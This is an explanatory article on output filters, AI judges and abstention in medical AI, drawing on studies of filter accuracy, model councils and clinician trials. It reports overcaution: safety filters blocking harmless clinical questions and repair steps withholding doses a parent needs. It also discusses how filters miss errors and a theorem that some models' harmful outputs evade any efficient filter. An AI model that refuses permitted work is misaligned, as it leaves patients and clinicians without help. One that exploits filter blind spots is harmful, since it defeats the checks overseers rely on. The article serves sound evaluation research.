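Sensitivity is the share of dangerous answers that a filter flags, and specificity is the share of safe answers that it lets through. But a doctor who sees a flag needs to know how likely the flagged answer is to be dangerous. The share of flagged answers that are dangerous is the filter's positive predictive value, and it depends on how common dangerous answers are.

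Suppose an AI gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 are dangerous, and a filter has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 180 of the dangerous answers and misses 20. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 safe answers, or 490. Only 180 of the 670 flags are right, so the positive predictive value is 27%. If π is the share of all answers that are dangerous,

positive predictive value = sensitivity × π ÷ [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)].

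The filter still cuts the share of dangerous answers from 2% before filtering to 0.2% among those that pass. But if a better AI gave only 20 dangerous answers in 10,000, the same filter would catch 18 of them and wrongly flag 499 safe answers. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged answers that are dangerous, would be 3.5%. As AI improves, a filter must become more specific to keep the same positive predictive value.

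A rate of 2% is plausible for errors in general but may be too high an estimate for dangerous ones. *Novelty to necessity* cites an evaluation of 450 clinical consultations that found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. Most of the errors were minor.

Testing many claims also produces more false alarms. If a filter has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each true claim, and these mistakes are independent, it will flag almost 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of entirely correct answers with ten claims.

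### Moving the threshold

Many filters give each answer a risk score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the dangerous answers but also flags more of the safe ones. The table shows three possible settings of the filter in the example. The accuracy figures for the lenient and strict settings are invented.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Dangerous answers missed | Safe answers flagged | Positive predictive value |
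|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 99.5% | 80 | 49 | 71% |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 20 | 490 | 27% |
| Strict | 98% | 80% | 4 | 1,960 | 9% |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting catches 60 more dangerous answers and flags 441 more safe ones, or about seven false alarms for each extra catch. Moving from the middle to the strict setting adds about 92 false alarms for each extra catch. If missing a dangerous answer does 50 times as much harm as withholding a safe one, the middle setting is the best of the three.

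If missing a dangerous answer is 50 times as bad as flagging a safe one, and the score is a calibrated probability of danger, the filter should flag any answer that scores above 1 ÷ (1 + 50), or about 2%. The right ratio depends on the use. A system that recommends chemotherapy doses should have a much lower threshold than one that answers questions about diet.

### How accurate have AI judges been?

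*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) compared an AI judge, the small OpenAI model GPT-5.4-nano, with physicians. The judge checked for unsafe overconfidence, meaning a definite diagnosis or treatment plan that the available information did not justify. It labeled 44% of 120 answers unsafe, while the majority of three physicians labeled 6.7% unsafe. The judge's positive predictive value was 15%, meaning that the physician majority agreed with 15% of its unsafe labels.

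The judge flagged every answer that a majority of the physicians considered unsafe, but there were only about eight. To estimate sensitivity better, Afrasyab gathered another 72 answers from situations likely to produce unsafe ones, such as questions with important details removed. The physicians could assess 66 of these, and a majority considered six unsafe. The judge flagged all six, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 61% to 100%. Its specificity was 55%, which would produce 4,410 false alarms among the 9,800 safe answers in the earlier example.

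A different judge, Claude Sonnet 5, applied the same criteria much less strictly. Of the 3,534 answers that both judges assessed, GPT-5.4-nano alone flagged 1,147 and Claude alone flagged 15. Two physicians reviewed a sample of the answers that only GPT-5.4-nano had flagged, and agreed with Claude on all 46 they could assess. In the enriched set, Claude's specificity was 98%, but it assessed only one answer in that set that the physicians considered unsafe, so the study does not show how many unsafe answers it would miss.

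A filter can also look more accurate in testing than it would be in use if the test set contains a higher share of dangerous answers. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* gives its classifiers average F1 scores of 82% to 87%, where F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. If both were 87% on a test set in which half the answers were dangerous, specificity would also be 87%. If only 2% of answers were dangerous, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 12%.

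The same caution applies to a filter that compares answers with a database of medical facts and the links between them. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the filter had a sensitivity of 91.9% and a positive predictive value of 81.3%. Its developers tested it on models trained on planted misinformation, where bad answers may have been much more common than in ordinary use.

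### Does filtering remove harmful answers?

Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, measured how many harmful answers remained after filtering. Four language models answered simulated patients' questions about preparing for a colonoscopy. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, checked the answers using the hospital's full instructions, and the filter replaced any answer marked wrong with advice to contact a healthcare provider. Human raters had already identified the harmful answers, meaning those that could lead to poor bowel preparation, broken medication or fasting rules, or a cancelled procedure.

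| Model answering | Answers | Harmful before filtering | Harmful after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 251 | 33 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 237 | 30 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 250 | 9 | 8 |
| o3 | 231 | 10 | 9 |

The filter removed 36 of the 82 harmful answers, but only two of the 19 from the strongest models. Those models are now old, but the pattern matters because hospitals will prefer strong models, whose remaining mistakes may be harder to detect.

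In a sample of 252 answers, the judge agreed with the experts about whether an answer was correct 86.1% of the time. It found 58% of the wrong answers, and 56% of the answers it flagged were wrong. Together, these figures imply that about 40 of the 252 answers were wrong, so a filter that passed everything would have been almost as accurate, at about 84%.

Some of the disagreements arose because the judge, DeepSeek-R1, correctly flagged errors that the experts had accepted as harmless. One answer, for example, had wrongly classed Tylenol as an anti-inflammatory drug.

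Other studies report far better results, but they measure success by the system's own scores. In CareGuardAI, a component called the controller assesses the patient's question and tells the model what to avoid before it answers. On 200 questions, the version without the controller blocked 61% of answers, and the full system blocked 0.5%. The release thresholds were the same, so the difference came from the drafts, which the controller had made more cautious. But the system's own raters scored the answers, and no clinician checked whether the released answers were safe or the blocked ones dangerous. In a separate test, the rater for invented content gave a false answer a higher risk score than a true one only about 77% of the time. The 99.5% pass rate could therefore partly reflect dangers that the raters missed.

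Wu and colleagues' filter cut the rate of rule violations reaching users from 65% to 3% for a small model, Qwen 7B, and from 11% to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates count only the kinds of violations that the filter's rules cover. In a small separate study with a different model, one physician reviewed 30 answers that the filter had passed and considered five potentially harmful, including two that could be catastrophic. All five involved clinical reasoning that the rules did not cover, such as a misread laboratory result. With only 30 answers reviewed, the true rate of potentially harmful answers could be anywhere from 7% to 34%.

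### Safe answers that filters block

The filter delivered 99.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers after repair. It delivered only 21.5% of Qwen 7B's answers, blocking 30% and escalating the rest. A filter can thus make a weak model look safe largely by withholding its answers. The physician also reviewed 20 intercepted cases but saw only the standard message that replaced each answer, so the review does not show how many of the original answers were safe.

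General-purpose safety filters can also block legitimate medical questions. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran four such filters on 1,000 harmless clinical questions from a medical exam dataset.

| Filter | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 7.4% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 5.3% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-3B | 3.8% |
| OpenAI-omni-moderation | 0.2% |

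One wrongly blocked question asked which infusion rates of two sedating drugs slow breathing in intensive care patients and how clinicians can prevent this. The experiment tested the filters on questions, not answers, so error rates for answers could be higher or lower. The filters also look for harmful subjects, so a question about overdoses may trigger them more readily than a calmly worded sentence that gives the wrong dose.

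Repair has a similar drawback. Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that CareGuardAI may refer low-risk questions to healthcare providers unnecessarily. In one example, a parent asks what to give a child with a temperature of 101°F. The draft gives doses of two medicines, while the repaired answer says that over-the-counter medicines may help but advises seeing a professional. Removing doses that ignored the child's weight was sensible, but the parent still doesn't know what to give. In the colonoscopy study, 44% of the judge's flags were on correct answers, and each of those flags would have sent a patient to ask a clinician something the AI had already answered. Kaumenova and colleagues did not count these as failures, but they warned that such a filter would probably be counterproductive in practice.

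### How should a hospital validate a filter?

To validate a filter, clinicians first label answers without seeing its verdicts. Several clinicians should label each answer, because they often disagree about safety. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), two medically trained annotators gave the same rating to safety guidance in only 56.8% of 88 conversations. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* found less agreement about safety than about other qualities of medical advice. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.44 to 0.50. Clinicians can also label carelessly. Afrasyab excluded one physician's ratings of 90 answers because the physician had called 88% of them unsafe, compared with 6% in another set, and had given nearly identical reasons for 79 of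 the 90.

Disagreement among clinicians can make an AI judge look better than it is. In the cancer study, the judge matched at least one of the two annotators on safety guidance 92% of the time, but matched them individually only 65.9% and 76.1% of the time. The first figure is higher because matching either of two people who often disagree is fairly easy. The judge was also too lenient, unlike Afrasyab's, which was too strict. It rated 61 of the 88 conversations as strong, while the annotators rated 42 as strong after resolving their differences. A hospital therefore can't assume that AI judges err on the side of caution.

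Validating a filter also requires enough dangerous answers. A filter with a true sensitivity of 90% catches all of *n* dangerous answers with probability 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 29. A filter would therefore have to catch 29 out of 29 to give reasonable confidence that its sensitivity exceeds 90%. If 2% of answers are dangerous, clinicians would have to label about 1,450 answers to find that many dangerous ones. Showing that sensitivity exceeds 99% would take about 300 dangerous answers without a miss.

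Researchers can save work by choosing questions that are likely to produce dangerous answers, as Afrasyab did, but they must then recalculate the positive predictive value for the rate of dangerous answers in ordinary use. They should not choose only answers the filter has flagged, because the sample would then contain none of the dangerous answers it missed.

Evaluations should report results separately for each type of harm. If 180 of 200 dangerous answers contain dosing errors and 20 miss an emergency, a filter that catches all of the first group and none of the second has an overall sensitivity of 90%. *MedFailBench* (Ozkan, 2026) proposes six categories, including missed urgent escalation, unsafe remote dosing and false reassurance at discharge, with a severity scale from 1 to 5. The categories are a useful starting point, but the benchmark has only 44 synthetic cases, all reviewed by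 one clinician. A minimum of 29 dangerous answers per category would require 174 in total.

Developers also use AI judges to measure whether a change has made a model safer. Afrasyab tested an instruction that told models to list missing evidence and avoid firm conclusions without it. The measured reduction in unsafe overconfidence was 24.7 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, but 13.1 points with Claude Sonnet 5 judging the same answers. Both results showed an improvement, but a hospital would need clinicians to label a sample of answers to find out how large the improvement was.

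## Which dangerous answers do output filters miss?

A filter that only tests the claims in a draft cannot detect an omission, such as the 82-year-old's missing diuretic. Detecting a missing treatment or referral requires working out what a good answer would contain, which takes far more medical knowledge than checking a dose.

### How often does AI advice leave out something vital?

*First, do NOHARM* provides the most detailed evidence. The researchers chose 100 real cases, ten from each of ten specialties, in which primary care doctors had messaged Stanford specialists for advice about a patient. They rewrote the cases to conceal the patients' identities. Specialists then approved ten changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. The original 100 cases and the resulting 1,000 variants make up the benchmark's 1,100 tasks.

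The researchers also compiled a list of 4,249 actions that a doctor might consider in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counts as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counts as an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians considered the potential harm severe.

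In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the next dose, with precautions. A good filter could catch that error because the dangerous advice is in the text. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose, consulting the patient's oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. If it had left out the referral, a filter might have missed the omission because the rest of the advice would still have been sound.

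The main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, following the advice exactly could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and this share was larger in systems with lower overall scores.

Developers can prevent some omissions before any filter runs. Telling general-purpose models to give complete advice improved their scores, though the same instruction made the clinical tools worse. Irrelevant changes to the case details lowered every system's worst-case score, so a system that gives a complete answer for one description of a patient may give an incomplete one when the same patient is described differently.

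The percentages describe the potential harm if a doctor followed the advice and did nothing else, not the number of patients injured. A doctor would often add a missing step unprompted. The grading software was strict about implied steps, but it agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another, so grading mistakes alone are unlikely to explain why omissions were so common.

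### Why can blocking an answer do harm?

The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser that always recommended doing nothing. Its advice could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the AI systems. Blocking an answer has the same effect unless somebody else supplies the advice. If a filter blocked every answer from the worst system and nobody replaced them, the share of cases that could lead to severe harm would rise from 24.6% to 37%.

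When a filter blocks an answer, a doctor usually takes over, so the value of blocking depends on how well the doctor does. Let *q* be the chance of severe harm when the AI's answer is missing, and suppose that every dangerous answer would cause severe harm if someone followed it. Blocking flagged answers then reduces severe harm only if the filter's positive predictive value exceeds *q*. In the earlier example, 27% of the flagged answers were dangerous. If a competent doctor took over and *q* was 5%, blocking a hundred flagged answers would reduce the number of severely harmed patients from 27 to 5. If nobody took over and *q* was 37%, the number would rise from 27 to 37.

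The average *q* may also be too optimistic for flagged answers, because an AI probably makes dangerous mistakes more often on difficult cases, where a doctor working alone is also more likely to be wrong.

Blocking is a particularly poor response to an omission. If an answer recommends the right antibiotic but omits an urgent referral, blocking it deprives the doctor of the antibiotic advice as well. It would be better to add the referral or show the answer with a warning that it may be incomplete, but both require software that can detect the omission.

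### Can a second AI fill the gaps?

One way to find omissions is to give another AI the case and the draft answer and ask it to improve the draft. For the 82-year-old, a reviewer that recognised heart failure from his record could add diuretics to the answer.

The NOHARM study tested teams of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams a model revised its own answer, in others a different model revised it, and in others one model combined several independent answers. Answers scored higher for including appropriate actions and leaving out inappropriate ones, with more weight on severe errors. Teams did not always outscore the best single model, and a badly arranged team could do worse than one model alone. The gains depended on having a strong model do the final review.

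*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, in three councils of four, on 100 written cases of eye disease. One council contained companies' flagship models, another their faster and cheaper models, and the third open-source models. Each member answered the case independently, then reviewed and ranked all four anonymized answers. One member, the chair, then wrote a final answer based on the answers and reviews. An AI judge compared the results with reference answers by ophthalmologists.

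| | Harmful answers, single models | Harmful answers, council | Correct diagnosis, single models | Correct diagnosis, council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagship** | 22.5% | 10.0% | 90.8% | 95.0% |
| **Fast** | 31.8% | 16.0% | 86.5% | 96.0% |
| **Open-source** | 38.5% | 22.0% | 83.2% | 91.0% |

A second AI judge rated the single models more harshly than the first judge did, and it also found less harm in the councils' answers than in the single models', by 9 to 17.5 percentage points. No clinician systematically checked the judges' verdicts, and the two judges agreed only moderately about which answers were harmful. The evidence that the councils reduced harm is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much they reduced it.

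Councils made fewer omissions and fewer harmful recommendations than single models, but they reduced omissions less. Per hundred answers, the number with a harmful recommendation, with or without an omission, fell from about 17 to 6, while the number that were harmful only because of an omission fell from about 14 to 10. Omission was therefore the only problem in a larger share of the councils' harmful answers (60.4%) than of the single models' (44.5%).

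Misaghi and colleagues suggest that the search for consensus may discard relevant points that only some members raised. The answer format may also have contributed to the omissions. Every answer, including the council's, had to list five next steps in one sentence each, so the chair could add a missing step only by dropping or merging others.

The table compares each council with the average of its members, which makes councils look better than a comparison with the best member would. GPT-5.2 alone gave harmful answers in 9% of cases, while the council it belonged to did so in 16%. A hospital that knows which model is best for its patients might do better using only that model. A council also needs nine model runs for every case (four answers, four reviews and a final answer), which adds cost and delay. A council makes more sense for a hospital that must use weaker models, perhaps because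 it cannot send patient data to an outside company.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

A common objection to AI reviewers is that models learn from much of the same text and so have the same gaps in their knowledge. Suppose a model omits something vital in 10% of cases, and a reviewer would also miss it in 10% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it in only 1% of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, both will miss it in 10%, and the reviewer will catch none of the model's omissions.

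The eye disease results fall between these extremes. The study's figures imply that single flagship models gave harmful answers in about 22 of every 100 cases, and that the flagship council did so too in about eight of those 22. The council avoided harm in the other 14, but gave harmful answers in about two cases that the single model had handled safely. If the council's harmful answers had been unrelated to the single model's, they would have coincided in only about two cases in 100, instead of eight.

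Shared training data is only one possible reason for the overlap. Other possible reasons are that some cases are hard for any model and that the council had read the single model's answer before writing its own. Missing information can have the same effect. If nobody has recorded a patient's swollen ankles, no reviewer can use them as evidence of heart failure, whatever its training.

The NOHARM researchers found that having a model review another model's answer produced better results than self-review, by an average of 2.6 percentage points. They compared teams of the same size with the same final reviewer, so the difference was not due to a stronger reviewer. This suggests that different models make partly different mistakes. But the advantage was fairly small, and the choice of final reviewer mattered more.

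The benchmark may miss some omissions that language models share. Eight models proposed the actions, which physicians then reviewed and rated. An action that none of the models suggested could still be missing from the list, and a system would lose no marks for leaving it out.

Models also differ in how they judge harm. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five models score 2,849 medical answers for seven kinds of harm, including false information and loss of privacy. Gemma3-27B scored social harm at about twice the jury's average, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored false or incomplete information at only 40% of the average. *No-Harm-Jury* uses the median of the five scores, which limits the effect of one or two unusual judges but doesn't help if three of the five underrate the same harm. Ministral-14B, which had written the answers, was also one of the five judges, so the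 jury was not fully independent of the answers it assessed.

### Could a better filter catch everything?

Better medical knowledge and more varied reviewers should reduce the number of errors that filters miss. However, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no filter design can eliminate these errors for every possible model, under the cryptographic assumption that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

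The theorem concerns filters that receive a model's question and answer but not its internal workings. According to the theorem, for any language model M whose outputs are harmless, there is another model M′, about as fast as M, and a standard of harm by which the outputs of M′ are harmful. No efficient filter can distinguish the outputs of M′ from those of M. An efficient filter is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Such a filter may take longer than the model, so a somewhat more powerful filter would not help.

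The standard of harm can reflect an answer's long-term effects, even if nobody can assess them in the time a filter has to run. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex cost-cutting plan for a company that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of client. Each step might look reasonable to a reviewer even if the plan as a whole would do harm.

The theorem does not show that filters fail on ordinary errors. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, states that output filters are trivial to build when it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful. The excessive dose of clarithromycin is one such case. The missing diuretic is harder to detect because no simple rule covers it, but a competent doctor could notice it from the patient's record. A filter would need medical knowledge to do the same, and the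 theorem gives no reason to think that software cannot acquire it.

The theorem shows only that there could be a model whose outputs filters cannot check, not that any model now in use is like this. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain this limit for a related theorem about filtering users' questions. The undetectable behaviour belongs to a model built for the proof, not to an arbitrary model that somebody has trained honestly. The output-filtering theorem also relies on a model built for its proof, with a standard of harm chosen to go with it. It therefore does not show how well filters can enforce a standard that doctors have already fixed, such as a list of dangerous drug combinations.

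### Can judgment be left to a separate system?

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. If they are right, a developer who ignores harm while building a powerful model cannot rely on a separate checker to decide which of its outputs are acceptable. In the later version of the paper, they also recommend that government auditors have access to a model's internals, such as the numbers it learned in training.

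The theorem supports this conclusion if "safe" means guaranteed for every possible model and standard of harm. It does not show that a separate checker is useless for a particular model and a defined set of errors. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites the theorem while arguing that nobody can guarantee that AI systems will always behave as people intend, but he accepts that such worst-case results leave room for success in restricted settings. A drug-interaction filter operates in such a setting because it checks a fixed list of drugs and has a clear rule for each pair.

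The evidence on omissions supports a weaker version of the claim about intelligence and judgment. A reviewer can add a missing referral only if it can interpret the case well enough to detect that the patient needs one. This may be why the NOHARM teams improved only with a strong final reviewer. But the reviewer does not have to be part of the model that wrote the answer. Reviewing another model's work produced better results than self-review, which is a reason to use a separate reviewer.

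Großmann also considers the objection that a system can be good enough without being perfect. He accepts this for many applications, but warns that even rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. At the rates in the earlier example, a filter checking a million answers would stop 18,000 dangerous ones but let another 2,000 through.

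## What do clinicians do when the AI withholds its answer?

Whether abstention helps patients depends on which answers the AI withholds and on how well doctors manage without them. Researchers have worked on the first question since at least 1970, but only a few experiments have addressed the second.

### When should an AI abstain?

The simplest method is a confidence threshold, below which the AI abstains. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out where to set it. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention carries a penalty of *c*. If the AI's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*. Abstaining is better when this exceeds *c*, so the AI should answer only if *p* is above 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, which means answering only when *p* is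 above 80%. Asked whether a patient has pneumonia, the AI would then abstain whenever it estimated the chance at between 20% and 80%.

Chow's rule gives the best possible results only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. But small errors matter only near the threshold, because the rule depends only on whether a case's probability is above or below 80%.

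*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for abstaining. A case may be ambiguous, for example because patients with the same recorded symptoms have different diseases, and more training data would not help. Or it may be novel, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Checking for both problems might not have caused the model to withhold the 82-year-old's wrong pneumonia score, since it was confident and had seen many patients of his age.

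### Accuracy against coverage

A higher threshold improves the accuracy of the answers doctors see, but it leaves them more cases to decide alone. Researchers use the term "coverage" for the share of cases that the AI answers. A system with very low coverage can be useless even if its answers are almost always correct.

Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and doctors follow every answer they see. The AI withholds its 200 lowest-confidence answers, 65% of which are right. Of the remaining 800, 770 (96%) are right.

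| | Correct among the 800 | Correct among the 200 | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shows everything | 770 | 130 | 900 |
| AI withholds 200, doctors get 75% of them right | 770 | 150 | 920 |
| AI withholds 200, doctors get 60% of them right | 770 | 120 | 890 |

Withholding the AI's answers leads to more correct decisions only if doctors get more than 65% of the withheld cases right, because the AI would have been right in 65% of them. If a developer tested doctors without any AI and found that they got 75% right, the developer would expect 200 withheld cases to yield 20 more correct decisions than the AI would have made. But if telling doctors that the AI has abstained lowers their accuracy to 60%, there will be 10 fewer correct decisions than the AI would have made.

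The threshold should also depend on the doctors' accuracy, because the penalty for abstaining, *c*, includes the chance that the doctor is wrong. Ignoring the doctor's time, *c* is 0.25 if doctors are right 75% of the time and 0.40 if they are right 60% of the time. The AI should therefore answer when its confidence is above 75% in the first case and above 60% in the second.

### Learning to defer

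A confidence threshold doesn't account for which cases doctors find easy. Learning to defer addresses this by training the system on past human decisions as well as correct answers, so that it withholds its answer on cases a person is more likely to get right than it is.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple version for picking out the photographs that contain an animal from those taken by automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The AI was right 97.2% of the time and individual volunteers 96.1%, but they made different mistakes. Dividing the pictures perfectly between them would have raised accuracy to 99.4%. The software searched for the range of AI scores where handing pictures to people helped most. In the chosen setting, it handed over about 1% of the pictures, which would cut the human work from about 300 hours a month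 to three.

Estimates like these use decisions that people made before anyone told them that an AI had abstained. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) made a similar assumption in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, which tested software that hides doubtful warnings from simulated emergency doctors. The simulated doctors always accepted warnings about certain patients, such as the elderly, and accepted one in five of the rest. When the software hid a warning, the simulation used the decision in the hospital record. Hiding warnings produced better results than the doctors alone when the AI was more accurate than the doctors, but Brown and colleagues acknowledge that real doctors might react differently.

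### Showing several possible answers

An AI that is unsure can also show several possible answers. Conformal prediction selects these so that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain the most common version in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*.

Suppose a model gives a probability to each of several skin conditions, and its developer has 99 past cases with known diagnoses that the model did not train on. For each case, the software calculates a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct diagnosis, so a high score means the model did badly. The software takes the 90th smallest score as its cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, the set for a new patient contains every condition with a probability of at least 15%. A patient with probabilities of 55% for melanoma, 30% for a harmless mole and 10%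 for a wart would get a set containing melanoma and mole.

If the new patient is like the past ones, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 90 is therefore at least 90%. For *n* past cases and an accepted error rate α, the cut-off is the ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉th smallest score, and the guarantee is

Pr(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α.

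This holds even for a poor model, although its sets will be large. It requires the new and past cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new scanner or a change in the hospital's patients can break that condition.

The guarantee also holds only on average across patients. If one patient in ten were over 80, a system could reach 90% overall with sets that contain the right answer for only 45% of those patients and 95% of the rest. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes describe the sets as "personalized", which is a mistake. Developers can seek a guarantee for each age group, but this takes more data.

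The 90% is also an average over possible collections of past cases, although a hospital will probably use only one. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, using images of colon tissue. When they set the cut-off with only ten cases, 19% of the resulting systems included the right answer less than 85% of the time, but none did when they used 200 cases.

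A set of possible diagnoses can include the right one when the model's single answer is wrong. In a study of cancer classification, *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), the set contained the right answer for 79.7% of the samples that the model had misclassified. For one breast tumour, the set showed that the model could not determine HER2 status, which affects treatment, so the doctor would know to order another test. But a large enough set will always contain the right answer, and *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found that the sets often included classes that experts considered unlikely.

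*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets with the same guarantee. Varying the size evidently helped, perhaps because it showed people when the AI was unsure. Doctors still have to choose an answer from the set, and the set alone doesn't show which is most likely.

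### A trial with 259 clinicians

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians who know that an AI has abstained make the same decisions as they would without an AI. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine American states, mostly doctors in hospital medicine, and gave each nine written cases of acute respiratory failure based on real patients. The clinicians judged how likely each of three possible causes was and chose treatments.

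Clinicians had no AI help with the first three cases. In the other six, 125 clinicians saw all the model's scores, and 134 saw a version that withheld the scores most likely to mislead them. The researchers chose which scores to withhold using the known diagnoses, so the trial tests only how people respond to abstention. About 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. The table gives results for the diseases whose scores were mostly wrong.

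| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |

Withholding the scores removed almost all the extra unneeded treatment but did not reduce missed treatment. Clinicians who read "the model defers to you" left patients untreated about as often as clinicians who saw the wrong score. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

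The treatment figures make the result look clearer than it is. The researchers had chosen diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome before the study, and on that measure withholding the scores reversed nearly all the loss in accuracy. Clinicians missed more diagnoses with the scores withheld than without AI (46% versus 39%), but that difference was not statistically significant. The rise in missed treatment was significant, but the difference in treatment accuracy (55% versus 62%) was not. The cases without AI also always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected every comparison with them.

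Correct scores still helped clinicians. For the diseases that the model mostly got right, clinicians made correct treatment decisions 76% of the time without AI, 81% when they saw all the scores and 83% when the AI withheld some of its scores for other diseases. The model's predictions were mostly right in 107 instances and mostly wrong in 28. Weighting the results by these numbers gives rough overall accuracies of 73% without AI, 75% with every score and 77% with selective withholding. Withholding therefore had the highest estimated accuracy, despite the missed treatment. But a real filter would miss some wrong scores and withhold more right ones.

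### Why did abstention help with wildlife photographs?

Bondi and colleagues found that people were more accurate when told that an AI had abstained. They showed 198 people 80 Serengeti photographs that their system had deferred to humans and asked whether each contained an animal. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. Participants were right 61.9% of the time with the notice alone and 58.4% with no message.

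Showing the prediction lowered accuracy overall. The researchers had chosen photographs that the AI got right only half the time, and people tended to struggle with the same ones. Seeing the prediction alone raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points when the AI was right, because they often already agreed with it, and lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points when it was wrong. This supports hiding a doubtful prediction instead of showing it with a warning.

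Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice made people expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder. This may not help doctors as much, because rereading a patient's record may not resolve their doubt the way looking longer at a photograph can reveal a distant antelope.

The comparisons also differed, since Jabbour and colleagues compared abstention with having no AI at all, while everyone in the Serengeti experiment knew that an AI was involved. People who saw a deferral notice on some photographs may have assumed that the others were easy and looked at them less carefully. That would make the notice seem more helpful than it was. Bondi and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other tasks or to people with more expertise.

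### Why might clinicians undertreat?

Jabbour and colleagues propose two explanations, one of which is that clinicians take a withheld answer to mean that the patient does not have the disease. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* describes a similar effect in a breast screening study, in which doctors reading ambiguous mammograms were reassured when the computer marked nothing. But an unmarked mammogram did mean that the computer had found nothing, whereas the message "the model defers to you" gives no information about the patient.

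If clinicians took a withheld answer to mean "no", they should also have made fewer false positive errors than they did without AI. They did wrongly diagnose a disease less often (21%, compared with 28% without AI), though the difference may be due to chance. They gave unneeded treatment about as often as without AI.

The other explanation is that the remaining scores draw attention to the diseases they describe. A clinician who sees a high score for COPD and none for heart failure may think of COPD first and stop there. This would explain why abstention did no harm in the Serengeti task, which had only one question and so no other scores to distract people. But the two experiments differed in too many other ways to settle the matter. A better test would be to withhold all three scores for some patients. If the extra missed treatment disappeared, the visible scores were probably responsible.

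Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld scores (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4) than when they worked without AI (1.17). A doctor who thinks a case is difficult may hesitate to treat, even if she understood the notice.

The mix of withheld cases could also matter. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that systems that learn to defer hand over rare conditions disproportionately often. When such systems withheld answers for about 10% of a set of chest X-rays, they withheld them for 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung, a condition found in only about 3% of the training images.

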